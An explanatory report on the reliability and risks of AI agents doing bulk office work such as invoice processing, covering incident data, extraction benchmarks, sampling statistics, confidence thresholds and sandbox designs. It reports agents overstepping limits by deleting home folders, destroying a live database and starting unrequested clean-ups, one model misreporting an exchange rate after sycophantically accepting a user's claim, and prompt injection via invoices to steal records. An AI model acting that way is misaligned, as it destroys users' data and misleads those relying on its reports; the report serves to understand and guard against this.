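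The figures also depend on the choice of sources. Kumar and colleagues found real harm in 24% of their records on generative systems that had taken an action, and in 40% when they left out the ten websites that supplied the most records. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 reports they collected, usually a number, a date or a model's name, and the sources contradicted another two. In one of those two, an AI agent was blamed in a headline for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

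For office work, the largest gap is probably damage that people don't notice. People post on forums about a wiped drive, but hardly anyone reports an invoice filed under the wrong supplier. Users can't report damage they never discover, so the figure of 83% noticing at once is almost certainly too high for agent damage in general. The cases where the user stayed unaware came from security researchers. The collection also concentrates on coding agents, so it contains few errors inside ordinary documents.

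### Rates from controlled tests

Tests can measure how often agents make mistakes, because the researchers know how many times they ran the agent. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 incidents as exercises with artificial data and ran five current models on them. In one exercise, the ordinary step of checking a repair would wipe a live database. A control version set the same task with a temporary database. The models repeated the original mistake in 18% to 33% of the sessions that contained the trap, and in at most 1% of the control sessions. For mistakes about the target, such as a wrong path, the range was 17% to 21%.

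These figures measure how often an agent falls into a trap that people already know about. Many folders may contain no such trap, so the figures don't mean that a fifth of all file jobs end in disaster. But the invoice folder does contain one, because the corrected Hartmann invoice would overwrite the original, and nothing in the agent's instructions draws attention to it.

Wang and colleagues also found that adding a warning after each tool result that named the danger and its consequence reduced harm for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they added a note of the same length that didn't mention the danger, most of the harm remained. It therefore makes sense to tell the agent about any trap you know of, such as duplicate names or files whose contents are still in the cloud, though this works only for dangers that someone has already spotted.

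Newer models do somewhat better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did harm in 12% of sessions on 63 of the exercises, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models, and it did not repeat the iCloud mistake that had destroyed 110 legal documents. But progress hasn't been steady. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, although the rates remained low. OpenAI reports that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks.

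Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly affect such rates. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tests how often agents take steps that nobody asked for while doing harmless tasks. Claude Code never did so when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, but it did in 17.1% of the same scenarios without that statement. The full test covered 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field. People rarely spell out these limits, so the higher figure may be closer to everyday use. A sentence such as "move and rename files only, and only in this folder" is easy to add, but the photo deletions show that an agent can ignore it.

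The numbers look much smaller when measured per command. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents that repair and maintain computer systems, reports that a review of 16,511 commands flagged 27, including 3 destructive file operations. The paper cautions that this is not a calibrated estimate of risk. A per-command rate would also be hard to apply to the invoices, because one command may move a single file or all 1,200.

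## How accurate is bulk document processing, and how much must a person check?

An agent can keep every file in the right place and still enter wrong values in a spreadsheet. Good models now read most fields correctly, but even a low error rate leaves some errors in a batch of 1,200 documents. The owner needs to know roughly how many errors there are and which documents a person should read.

Both accuracy and the amount of checking needed depend on the task. When an agent extracts fields such as a date or a total, its usual errors are misread digits and values taken from the wrong place on the page. When it classifies or names documents, it can choose the wrong label or overlook a document that needed one. When it rewrites text, it can damage passages that nobody wanted to change.

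### Extracting fields

Researchers at the Singapore bank OCBC had two lighter models extract up to 19 fields from each of 500 real invoices. Qwen3.6-27B got 51.7% of the values right and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got 53.8% (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Perception, Layout, and Validation*). A postal address counted as wrong if a single letter or digit differed. This strict scoring probably accounts for some of the errors, but the models would still be a poor choice for unchecked bookkeeping.

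Stronger systems do much better. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 systems on 370 business documents of 67 types. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 93.6% on a measure that penalises wrong, missing and invented values. LlamaExtract, a specialised product, came first with 95.6%, though the company that sells it also built the benchmark. Codex cost 27.8 US cents per page and LlamaExtract 8.1 cents, or about $334 and $97 for 1,200 one-page invoices.

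The typical errors in that benchmark would be easy to miss in invoice data. Models confuse similar dates, identifiers and amounts, or pick the wrong one of several plausible mentions. They also fill in fields that are blank on the page, so an invoice without a due date could get one in the spreadsheet that looks just like the real ones.

Poor scans make errors more likely. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), which tests a system for predicting extraction errors, found that the best predictor was how clearly ordinary text-recognition software could read the part of the page containing the value. It also reports 99.1% accuracy on the 80% of fields that its system would handle automatically, compared with a base rate of 73.3%. If the base rate is the share of all fields that were correct, these figures can't describe the same set of fields, because the correct fields within that 80% would already make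 up 79.3% of the total.

*Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) found that a model can reach a different decision when the same document is in a different file format. Converting all documents to one well-tested format first reduced these differences far more than running the model three times and taking the majority answer.

### A government deployment

*Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, now in government use in Bangladesh, that drafts digital records from handwritten land registers. A member of staff reviews every draft and a second person approves it. The registers contain personal data and may not leave government offices, so the model runs on a single graphics card on site. Its developers trained it on about 130,000 pages that people had already typed up.

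On villages that were not in the training data, the model's average field score was 95.0% for index pages and 96.8% for full records. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the commercial models tested, reached 78.7% and 81.2%, even with two solved pages as examples. Handwritten Bengali is much harder to read than a printed invoice, so the gap is likely to be smaller for a firm processing invoices. But a model that does well on ordinary documents can evidently do much worse on unusual ones, so a few handwritten delivery notes among the invoices would be worth handling separately.

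The researchers also timed four operators and found that checking drafts was about three times as fast as typing. On the index pages, every content field was right on 59 of 60 checked pages and on 56 of 60 typed pages. The difference is too small to prove that checking is more accurate, but the errors on the typed pages show that people make mistakes in this work too. The study did not measure whether reviewers start accepting drafts without looking after months of use, which can also happen with approval prompts.

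### Skipped files and missing rows

A model can read every value it extracts correctly and still miss records because it stops too early. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those with more than fifty. Commercial models often cut off long lists of records, while coding agents kept more of them but cost more.

Even though most invoices are short, an agent that puts hundreds of them into one prompt and asks for a single table has in effect created a long document. The table could end at invoice 800 and still look complete. The agent could also have started with an incomplete file list, as with the search tool that returns at most 100 files. It is safer to have a simple program go through the folder and give the model one invoice at a time, saving each result before starting the next. If the run is interrupted, it can resume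 after the last saved result.

### Classifying and naming

Labels need two measures of accuracy. Precision is the share of documents given a label that belong under it. Recall is the share of documents belonging under a label that were given it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user complaints about agents, tested GPT-5.5 on sorting such complaints by type of failure. Precision averaged 0.81 across the types, but recall averaged only 0.54. The older GPT-5.1 did better, so the study used that model instead.

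Complaints are vaguer than invoices, but the same figures show why the check has to include some of the unlabelled files. Suppose 40 of the 1,200 files are credit notes, which reduce what the firm owes. With a recall of 0.54, the agent would find about 22 of them and leave 18 among the ordinary invoices. Someone who reviews only the files labelled as credit notes would never see those 18.

When the agent names files by supplier, the owner can make the task easier by giving it a fixed list of suppliers and an "unknown" option. A program can then reject any name that isn't on the list, but it can't tell whether the agent chose the wrong supplier from the list. A newer model won't necessarily make that mistake less often. The only reliable way to measure how often it happens is to have a person label some of the firm's own files and compare those labels with the agent's choices.

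### Rewriting: the DELEGATE-52 test

The most detailed evidence on rewriting comes from *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, a Microsoft Research paper by Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026). It introduces DELEGATE-52, a benchmark built from 310 work environments in 52 professional fields, including accounting, recipes, subtitles, crystallography and program code. Each environment contains a real text document of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (pieces of words, so a few thousand words at most), five to ten editing tasks, and some related documents that the tasks do not need.

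Writing a correct answer for every edit would have been very expensive, so the researchers used pairs of edits in which the second edit undoes the first. One document is the ledger of a non-profit organisation. The researchers instruct the model to split it into a separate file for each expense category, then, in a fresh session, to merge the files back into one ledger sorted by date. A perfect model would restore the original ledger.

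A program then compares the restored document with the original and gives a reconstruction score, where 100 means the content is the same. Each field has its own comparison method. For recipes, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score sharply.

The main test runs ten such pairs of edits in a row, for 20 interactions in total, and each pair starts from the document the previous pair produced. The table gives results for eight of the 19 models. A severe failure is a loss of at least ten points in a single pair.

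| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 66.1 | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2 | 74.9 | 66.0 | 53% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
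| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The top three models lost 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was 50%. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after one pair of edits but were 16 points apart at the end, so a short trial is a poor guide to a model's performance on a long job.

Severe failures caused about 80% of the loss. Models restored the document almost perfectly in many rounds, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single round. Spot checks are therefore less reassuring, because a document can look fine after five edits and be badly damaged by the sixth. Weaker models mostly drop content, which a word or row count may reveal, while the strongest models mostly keep the content but introduce errors into it.

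Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Python code was the only field for which most models were ready, with 17 of the 19 reaching that score. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready for 11 of the 52 fields. People who know agents from programming may therefore trust them too much with other documents.

Giving the models tools did not help. The researchers built a basic harness that let models read files, write files and run code. The four models they tested in it scored six points lower on average than without it, and GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The tools made the prompts longer, and the models still often wrote out the files themselves instead of changing them with code. The benchmark leaves out tasks that a short program can do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet, so the result doesn't show that a program is a bad way to rename the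 invoices.

Scores also depended on document length. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000 tokens. Removing unneeded documents raised GPT 5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8. Tasks that split, merged or classified content were harder than local changes to the text. When an agent is editing a document, it therefore helps to keep the document short and leave unrelated files out of the connected folder.

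### How far do these results apply?

A loss of 25% does not mean an agent will get a quarter of the invoices wrong. The invoice job reads each PDF once, so an error on one invoice does not carry over to the next. The benchmark also counts errors from both the edit and its reversal, although people rarely ask an agent to undo its work in this way, and nobody looked at the document between the benchmark's steps.

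Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* similarly describes the benchmark as a stress test and the harness as too simple to represent commercial products, which may check their own results or use special tools for a file type. Microsoft sells such products, so it has an interest in saying this, but the paper itself also calls the harness basic.

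A different experiment suggests that passing text on does little harm by itself. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), strong models had to pass information along a chain faithfully. After six steps, readers of the last version could still answer at least 97.3% of the questions about the content. The paper concludes that the large losses arise when the steps transform the text or the model is weak.

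All the models in DELEGATE-52 date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones are clearly better at related work. *3DCodeEdit* (2026) tests edits to programs that generate three-dimensional objects. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 34.3 and GPT-5.4 averaged 40.1, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both from September, reached 67.6, which still leaves about a third of the edits wrong. In *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol completed 87.9% of the tasks in a spreadsheet benchmark. Newer models probably lose less of a document over 20 edits, but neither test measures this, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

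Some rewriting errors occur in a single pass. *EditPropBench* (2026) changes one fact in a scientific manuscript and tests whether the model also updates the sentences that depend on it. The best system missed about 30% of the difficult updates. In a contract, an agent could change the payment period from 30 days to 60 but leave a later reference to "the one-month period" unchanged. *EditPropBench* recommends a separate check for such follow-on changes.

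Each pass should start from the original, not from the agent's last version. If the owner wants the invoice spreadsheet in another layout, and later in another currency, they can keep the first checked extraction as a read-only file and have a program produce every other version from it. For a contract, they can keep a list of all the changes they want and, whenever they add a change, apply the whole list to the original. An error made in one version then doesn't carry over to the next.

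### How many errors should the owner expect?

If the agent gets 1% of the invoices wrong, a batch of 1,200 will contain 12 errors on average (1,200 × 0.01). If the errors are independent, the number will usually be between 5 and 19, and the chance that all 1,200 invoices are right is 0.99^1200, or about 6 in a million. Even a 50% chance of an error-free batch would require an error rate of about one in 1,730.

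The number of invoices with errors depends on whether the 1% refers to invoices or to fields. If the agent reads five fields per invoice and gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance that a whole invoice is right is 0.99^5, or 95.1%, so about 59 invoices would contain an error. A vendor's "99% accuracy" could mean either, so the owner should ask which.

In practice, errors come in clusters. An unusual layout can make the model misread every invoice from one supplier in the same way. Clustering doesn't change the expected number of errors, but it makes a batch more likely to have either none or a great many than if errors were independent.

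### What can a sample show?

The owner can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample against the PDFs. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that a sample of *n* invoices contains no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 4.9%. So if the owner finds no errors in 300 invoices, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes with no errors, the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

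By the same calculation, checking 30 invoices and finding no errors only rules out error rates above about 10%, so well over a hundred invoices could still be wrong. If the owner checks 300 and finds one error, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

Because the 300 checked invoices are a quarter of the batch, an exact calculation gives a slightly better result than the formula, with at most ten errors among the 900 unchecked invoices. Checking a sample still isn't enough for a payment run, since it estimates how many errors there are but corrects only the errors in the sample.

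The sample must be random, because the first 300 files may all come from the same months or the same few suppliers. Even a random sample can miss a cluster: if the agent misreads all six invoices from one supplier, there is an 18% chance that the sample includes none of them. Checking at least one invoice from each supplier helps catch such errors. With 200 suppliers, that adds fewer than 200 checks, because the sample will already include invoices from many of them.

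### Choosing which invoices a person reads

A more efficient method is to accept the results that are probably right and send the rest to a person. This requires a confidence score for each value and a threshold below which a person checks it. Raising the threshold gives people more to check but lets fewer errors through.

In the Bangladeshi system, a page passes if the model's confidence is at least 99% for every piece of every field. On 15 test villages, 2,702 index pages (52.8%) passed, and only 19 of them contained an error. People quickly check the pages that pass and fully review the rest. Jin and colleagues instead set a target error rate and measured how many invoice fields could pass without exceeding it. The table applies both sets of results to a batch of 1,200.

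| Source and setting | Pass | Errors among those that pass | Left for full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munim and colleagues, no threshold | 1,200 pages | about 158 | none |
| Threshold 0.965 | 842 pages | about 11 | 358 |
| Threshold 0.99 | 634 pages | 4 or 5 | 566 |
| Jin and colleagues, target 20% | 798 values | up to 160 | 402 |
| Target 10% | 593 values | up to 59 | 607 |
| Target 5% | 337 values | up to 17 | 863 |

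Lowering the threshold for the land records from 0.99 to 0.965 would save 208 full reviews and let through six or seven more errors, or about one extra error for every 32 reviews saved. This is worth doing if an error does less harm than the work of 32 reviews would justify preventing, which may well be true of an error in a file name but hardly of one in a bank account number.

The earlier rule *p* × *c* < *s*, which compares the average cost of errors with the saving per document, assumes that a person makes no mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) drops that assumption. Let *q* be the probability that a value is correct, *L* the loss from an error, *k* the cost of a review and *r* the probability that the value is still wrong after the review. Accepting the value costs (1 − *q*) × *L* on average, and reviewing it costs *k* + *r*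 × *L*. Review is therefore the cheaper choice if

*q* < 1 − *r* − *k*/*L*.

Suppose a review costs €0.50 and leaves 0.2% of values wrong. If a wrong total costs €200 on average, a person should check every total whose probability of being correct is below 99.55%. If a wrong due date costs €10, the threshold for due dates is 94.8%. A single threshold for all fields is generally not the best choice, as noted in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*.

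### Why the confidence score needs a test first

This works only if *q* is a real probability, and a model's stated confidence, such as "95% sure", usually isn't one. Jin and colleagues asked both models to give a confidence score with each value, then calculated how often a randomly chosen correct value had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. On the real invoices, the results were 70% and 74%, where 50% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect. With a target error rate of 10%, at most 1.6% of the values could pass on the basis of these scores.

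Asking the model the same question five times did not help. Repetition reveals errors that vary between answers, but for many errors, the model returned the same wrong value every time.

Combining several signals worked much better. Jin and colleagues checked how legible the value was, whether it appeared where that field normally does in similar documents, and whether a second model from another company had read the same value. With all signals combined, the figure rose to about 92%, and 49.4% of the values could pass. An owner who uses an ordinary office agent can copy at least the last check by having two different models read each invoice and sending every disagreement to a person.

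Some systems can also flag likely errors using the probability that the model assigns to each piece of its output. Munim and colleagues found that the lowest probability within a field was an excellent warning sign, while the probability of the first piece was close to useless for their index pages, because a misread digit is often not the first. They cite another study that recommends using the first piece. The best signal seems to depend on the documents, so the owner needs to test both on their own files.

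The owner has someone check a few hundred random invoices and sort the results by confidence score, then looks for a threshold above which almost everything is right. They then try the threshold on invoices from other suppliers, because a threshold often looks more accurate on the invoices used to choose it. In Bangladesh, the lowest threshold that gave 99% accuracy on one group of villages gave 98.7% on the test villages. Even with a threshold of 0.99, accuracy on the passed pages was below 99% in five of the 15 villages. The researchers suggest a stricter threshold for a new village, and a new supplier should similarly start with a full review.

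### Cheap automatic checks

A program can find errors that contradict something else on the invoice without using a confidence score. If the net amount is €924.37 and the tax is €175.63, the total must be €1,100.00, so a spreadsheet row with a total of €7,100 fails the check. The program should allow a one-cent difference for rounding. The check works only if the model copies all three amounts as printed. If it reads two and calculates the third, the amounts will always add up, even when one of the two is wrong.

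A European bank account number, or IBAN, contains two check digits for detecting errors. To check an IBAN, the program moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number (A with 10, B with 11 and so on) and divides the result by 97. The remainder must be 1. One misread digit changes the number by 1 to 9 times a power of ten, which is never divisible by 97, so the check catches every such error. It also catches two neighbouring digits in the wrong order, and only about one random number in 97 passes. But the check can't show that the account belongs to the supplier, so the program should also compare it with the account the firm last used for that supplier.

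Searching the PDF's text for each extracted value is another easy check. If a value is missing, the agent may have invented it or text recognition may have failed, so a person should check it. The search won't catch a due date entered as the invoice date, because both dates are on the page.

The program checks for skipped files by comparing the list of PDFs with the rows of the spreadsheet. Comparing only the totals is risky, since one missing invoice and one double entry still give 1,200 rows. Every file name should appear exactly once, either in the spreadsheet or on a list of files the agent couldn't read. That list also lets the model report a file as unreadable instead of guessing. Confirming that the files themselves survived the job requires separate checks. For invoices with many items, comparing the sum of the items with the net amount reveals missing lines.

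These checks use almost no resources, but they don't replace a human reader. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, the rules for totals and check digits added little, because the wrong values were mostly well-formed and the documents contained no numbers with check digits. The researchers expect the rules to help more with documents that contain IBANs.

### Asking the agent to check again

Ending the job with "now check your work for mistakes" can make the results worse. In *When Jev Helps and Hurts*, a separate AI component reviewed finished spreadsheet tasks and could send them back. This raised the success rate of the weakest model, GPT-5.4 mini, from 60.0% to 66.4%, but lowered the rate for all five stronger models. GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 87.9% to 81.1%. In one case the reviewer rejected a correct spreadsheet because of cells that were meant to be blank.

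Telling an agent that it has made a mistake is even riskier. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies how agents respond when told that correct work is wrong. In one task, a user pasted a line claiming that an approved exchange rate of 0.92 had changed to 0.88. GPT-5.6 Sol changed the rate in the file and described it as the live value, although nothing supported the user's claim. It is therefore safer to have the second model only list the values it disagrees with, and to have a person compare those with the PDF before anyone changes them.

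### How much human work is left?

For an overview of spending, the owner could run the automatic checks, read whatever they flag, and check 300 random invoices. For a payment run, a person should compare the supplier, amount and account number for every invoice with the PDF. If typing an invoice takes a minute, 1,200 of them take 20 hours. At the speed measured in Bangladesh, checking the agent's drafts would take just under seven hours, though the ratio may differ for printed invoices. The agent would then save about 13 hours, compared with 20 if nobody had to read the invoices.

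## What do limited permissions and a sandbox prevent?

Limited permissions and sandboxes restrict which files an agent's mistakes can damage, but they don't make the agent more accurate. Claude Code once deleted most of a Mac user's home folder by running a clean-up command that ended in `~/`. If it had run in a sandbox that allowed changes only in the project folder, the operating system would have blocked it from deleting the user's photos and documents. The command would probably still have deleted the project, because people usually keep projects inside the home folder and `rm` continues past files it can't delete.

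### How each layer works

The harness applies its own rules before an action starts. When a call to a built-in tool includes a path, the harness has to follow any links in that path to check it properly. Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access* describes a version of the Claude desktop app in which administrators decide which folders staff may connect. The app resolves each path to its actual location, so nobody can use a link to bypass those restrictions.

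When an agent runs a shell command, the harness can check only the command's text. Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, gives the example of a rule that forbids every command beginning with `git`. The agent can still run git from a script or another program. Zed considers such rules useful for guiding a well-behaved agent but says they won't stop an attacker.

An operating system sandbox acts later, when a program tries to open or change a file. Suppose the agent runs `python sort_invoices.py`:

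1. The harness starts Python with a list of folders that it may read or change.
2. The script tries to move a file. It can't do this itself and has to ask the operating system.
3. The operating system compares the file's real location with the list, then either moves the file or returns an error.
4. If the script starts another program, the same list applies to that program.

The wording of the command makes no difference here, because `rm`, Python and every other program have to make the same kind of request.

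On a Mac, a part of the system called Seatbelt enforces such lists. On Linux, a program called bubblewrap gives the command its own view of the disk, in which some folders are read-only and others are missing. Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), restricts access by path. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex normally combines bubblewrap with a filter that blocks certain requests to the kernel, and uses Landlock where a computer doesn't support this method. On Windows, Codex's stronger sandbox runs commands under separate accounts with few rights and adds firewall rules. Its fallback sandbox isolates the network less well.

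The whole agent, including its built-in tools, can run in a container, which is a separate environment with its own files. The computer's folders appear there only if someone shares them. A container uses the computer's kernel, while a virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Anthropic describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest form of separation.

That separation doesn't protect a folder the user shares with the virtual machine. Docker offers a free product that runs agents in small virtual machines. According to Docker's *Workspace trust*, the agent can change or delete any file in the shared folder without asking, and by default its changes reach the real files immediately.

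| Layer | What it limits | What it doesn't limit |
|---|---|---|
| Harness rules | Built-in tool calls, by tool and path | Files that a script opens without naming them in the command |
| Operating system sandbox | File and network access by a command and every program it starts | Tools that run outside the sandbox |
| Container | Everything that runs inside it | Changes to shared folders |
| Virtual machine | Everything that runs inside it, with a separate kernel | Changes to shared folders |

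None of these layers can tell whether a permitted change is correct, so none of them would have saved the overwritten Hartmann invoice.

### Why limits on files and the network need each other

Making a folder read-only protects its files from damage but doesn't prevent theft. If an agent can read the firm's tax records and connect to any website, malicious instructions in an invoice could cause it to send the records to a stranger. Limiting network access alone isn't enough either, because an agent that can change any file could alter a program or setting that is later used outside the sandbox, and gain network access that way. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* therefore describes both file and network limits as necessary for a sandbox to work.

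In Claude Code's sandbox, commands can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on connections to approved sites. Users choose whether to approve new sites. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the proxy checks the name of the site but not the contents of an encrypted connection. Approving a site where anyone can upload files, such as `github.com`, may therefore allow stolen data to be sent out of the sandbox. OpenAI similarly warns that its rules for Codex can't determine whether an approved site is trustworthy.

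Renaming and sorting files already on the disk doesn't require internet access, so the owner can turn the network off for commands. Anthropic points out that the company that runs the model still receives whatever the agent reads, with or without a sandbox.

### How current products set this up

The settings below come from the makers' own documentation.

| Product | On by default? | Where commands can write | What remains exposed |
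|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Yes | The current folder and temporary folders | Files in the current folder, and anything reached through connected apps or screen control |
| Claude Code | No | The current folder, once the user turns the sandbox on | Files in the current folder, and anything the built-in tools may change |
| Claude Cowork | Yes | A virtual machine and the connected folders | The connected folders, and anything reached through screen control |
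| Windows agent workspace | No | The agent's own account and the personal folders it may use | Everything in those personal folders |

#### Codex

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that Codex has no network access by default and asks before it edits files outside the current folder. If the folder has no version control, such as git, Codex recommends read-only mode. A folder of scanned invoices normally has none, so an owner who follows the recommendation starts with an agent that can read the files but has to ask before changing anything.

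Sandboxing and approval are separate settings. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the sandbox determines what a command can do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must ask to go further. "Full access" turns off both. A user who only wants fewer prompts can turn off approval prompts and keep the sandbox. A command that tries to exceed the sandbox's limits then fails without a prompt.

#### Claude Code

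Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow its permission rules instead, so the user has to restrict both. Sandboxed commands can write only in the current folder but can read almost the whole computer unless the user blocks more folders.

Anthropic also describes two ways a command can run without the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code displays a warning and runs commands without it. If the sandbox blocks a command, the agent may ask the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox. Each exception has a separate setting that turns it off. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside the Linux environment that Windows offers.

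Anthropic doesn't consider this sandbox sufficient for unattended work. It advises users who turn off approval prompts to run the whole program inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime. The runtime applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to the entire agent, including the built-in tools, but it is still in beta.

#### Claude Cowork

Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* explains that shell commands and code written by the agent run in a virtual machine, while the agent's file tools read and write connected folders directly on the computer. These tools keep working even if the virtual machine fails to start. The virtual machine therefore doesn't prevent an agent from using them to overwrite a real invoice.

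The virtual machine protects files the user hasn't connected. A script that deleted its home folder would delete files in the virtual machine and, at worst, in the connected folders, but not the user's other documents. New tasks on individual plans have run on Anthropic's servers since October, but the agent still changes connected folders through the desktop app, so this makes little difference to them.

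According to Anthropic, the agent can read and change every file in a connected folder that the user's account can reach. Connecting the whole Documents folder to rename some invoices exposes everything else in it. The file tools can also work on a connected network drive that the shell can't reach, so a blocked shell command doesn't mean the files on that drive are safe.

#### Windows

On Windows, the agent has its own account and session, so it can use programs while the user works in a different session. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) states that Windows creates the account only when the user turns the feature on. Because the account is separate, the agent's actions can be distinguished from the user's.

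In mid-2026, the workspace was still an experimental preview and off by default. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* describes it as more efficient than a full virtual machine but still isolated. The benefit depends largely on where people keep their files. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025) reports that the six folders the agent can request also include Music, Pictures and Videos, so they hold most of the files an ordinary user would mind losing.

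### The GPT-5.6 Sol deletions of July 2026

In July 2026, several people reported that Codex had deleted files while running OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The investor Matt Shumer lost nearly all the files on a Mac. The developer Joey Kudish said the agent had finished the task correctly and then started a clean-up nobody had requested. According to eWeek, the agent passed a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent (a second agent working on part of the job), which began deleting Kudish's home folder. Kudish recovered the files from backups. Vaughan recounts in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that another developer, Bruno Lemos, lost a live database after the agent decided to run destructive tests on it.

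OpenAI investigated "a handful of reports" that the model had deleted a user's home folder. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained that the model had tried to point `$HOME` to a temporary folder and then deleted the real one. He said this happened most commonly in full-access mode without a sandbox or an automated reviewer (quoted in Willison, 16 July 2026).

OpenAI's explanation doesn't include the exact commands, but document conversion shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent wants an office program to keep its settings in a temporary folder:

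`HOME=/tmp/convert soffice --convert-to pdf invoice.docx`

`rm -rf "$HOME"`

The first line changes `$HOME` only for the office program. In the second line, `$HOME` still has its usual value, so `rm` deletes `/Users/anna` instead of `/tmp/convert`. The quotation marks don't prevent this, because the path is valid.

This explanation doesn't cover some reported cases, such as a wrong path passed to a subagent or a destructive test on a database. Across all the reports, nothing outside the model seems to have limited the damage. Vaughan states that every reported deletion happened in full-access mode without a sandbox, but Sottiaux said only that this was the most common situation.

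Vaughan cites OpenAI's system card, which had already put the rate of destructive actions in an internal simulation at 0.019% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. Both rates are low, but the newer model's was about six times as high. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* adds that the model could look for another way to finish a task, even a destructive one, instead of asking the user. Instructions to be especially persistent made this worse. A request such as "Keep going until every invoice is sorted" may therefore be riskier than it sounds.

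Codex's default sandbox would have protected most of Shumer's files, because it allows changes only in the current folder and temporary folders. But `rm` could still have deleted the current folder's contents if that folder was inside the home folder. If the firm's agent had made the same mistake while working directly on the originals, it could have deleted the 1,200 invoices but not the tax records.

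Afterwards, Sottiaux announced new instructions for the model and more safeguards in the harness, and said that OpenAI would steer users towards safer modes, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*. Vaughan writes that from a 16 July release, Codex recognised more ways of writing a forced deletion. Renascence reported that by August Codex checked a deletion's target before running it, and that OpenAI had closed off one way users could turn on full access by accident. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* also mentions instructions not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`, and extra training against destructive behaviour.

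These changes probably make the same accident less likely, but they don't replace a sandbox. A check on deletion commands works only if it recognises the deletion, and a script can delete files without containing any familiar command. The check also wouldn't catch overwriting, which was slightly more common than deletion in the public reports.

In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user later reported that the contents of a friend's Documents folder on a Mac disappeared on 22 September 2026, the day the friend first used the Codex app. The sandbox was on, and the session log contained no command that moved or deleted the folder. The cause is unknown and may have had nothing to do with Codex. If the app itself moved the files, a sandbox around the agent's commands would not have stopped it.

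### What is the evidence that limits help?

Anthropic found that its sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84% when its own staff used it. At that rate, a job that would have interrupted the user 50 times would do so about eight times. The figure doesn't measure how many losses the sandbox prevented, and a firm processing invoices might see a larger or smaller reduction in prompts.

Among the publicly reported cases where Zhong and colleagues knew the extent of the harm, 29% involved damage to system files or the user's own files outside the project folder. Limiting where the agent can write addresses this damage. Another 13% exposed secrets outside the project, which calls for limits on reading and network access. In the remaining 58%, the harm stayed inside the project folder, where a sandbox normally allows changes. The collection isn't a random sample, and some of the agents were already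 in a sandbox, so these shares can't predict how many losses a sandbox would prevent. But they suggest that keeping the originals out of the writable folder matters at least as much as turning the sandbox on.

Sandboxes can also block real work or leave reachable files exposed. Zhong and colleagues found at least one of these problems in 41 of the 290 reports (14%). Both can happen on the same computer. For example, Claude Code's default settings could stop a conversion program from saving its preferences in the home folder but would let it read tax records in the same folder.

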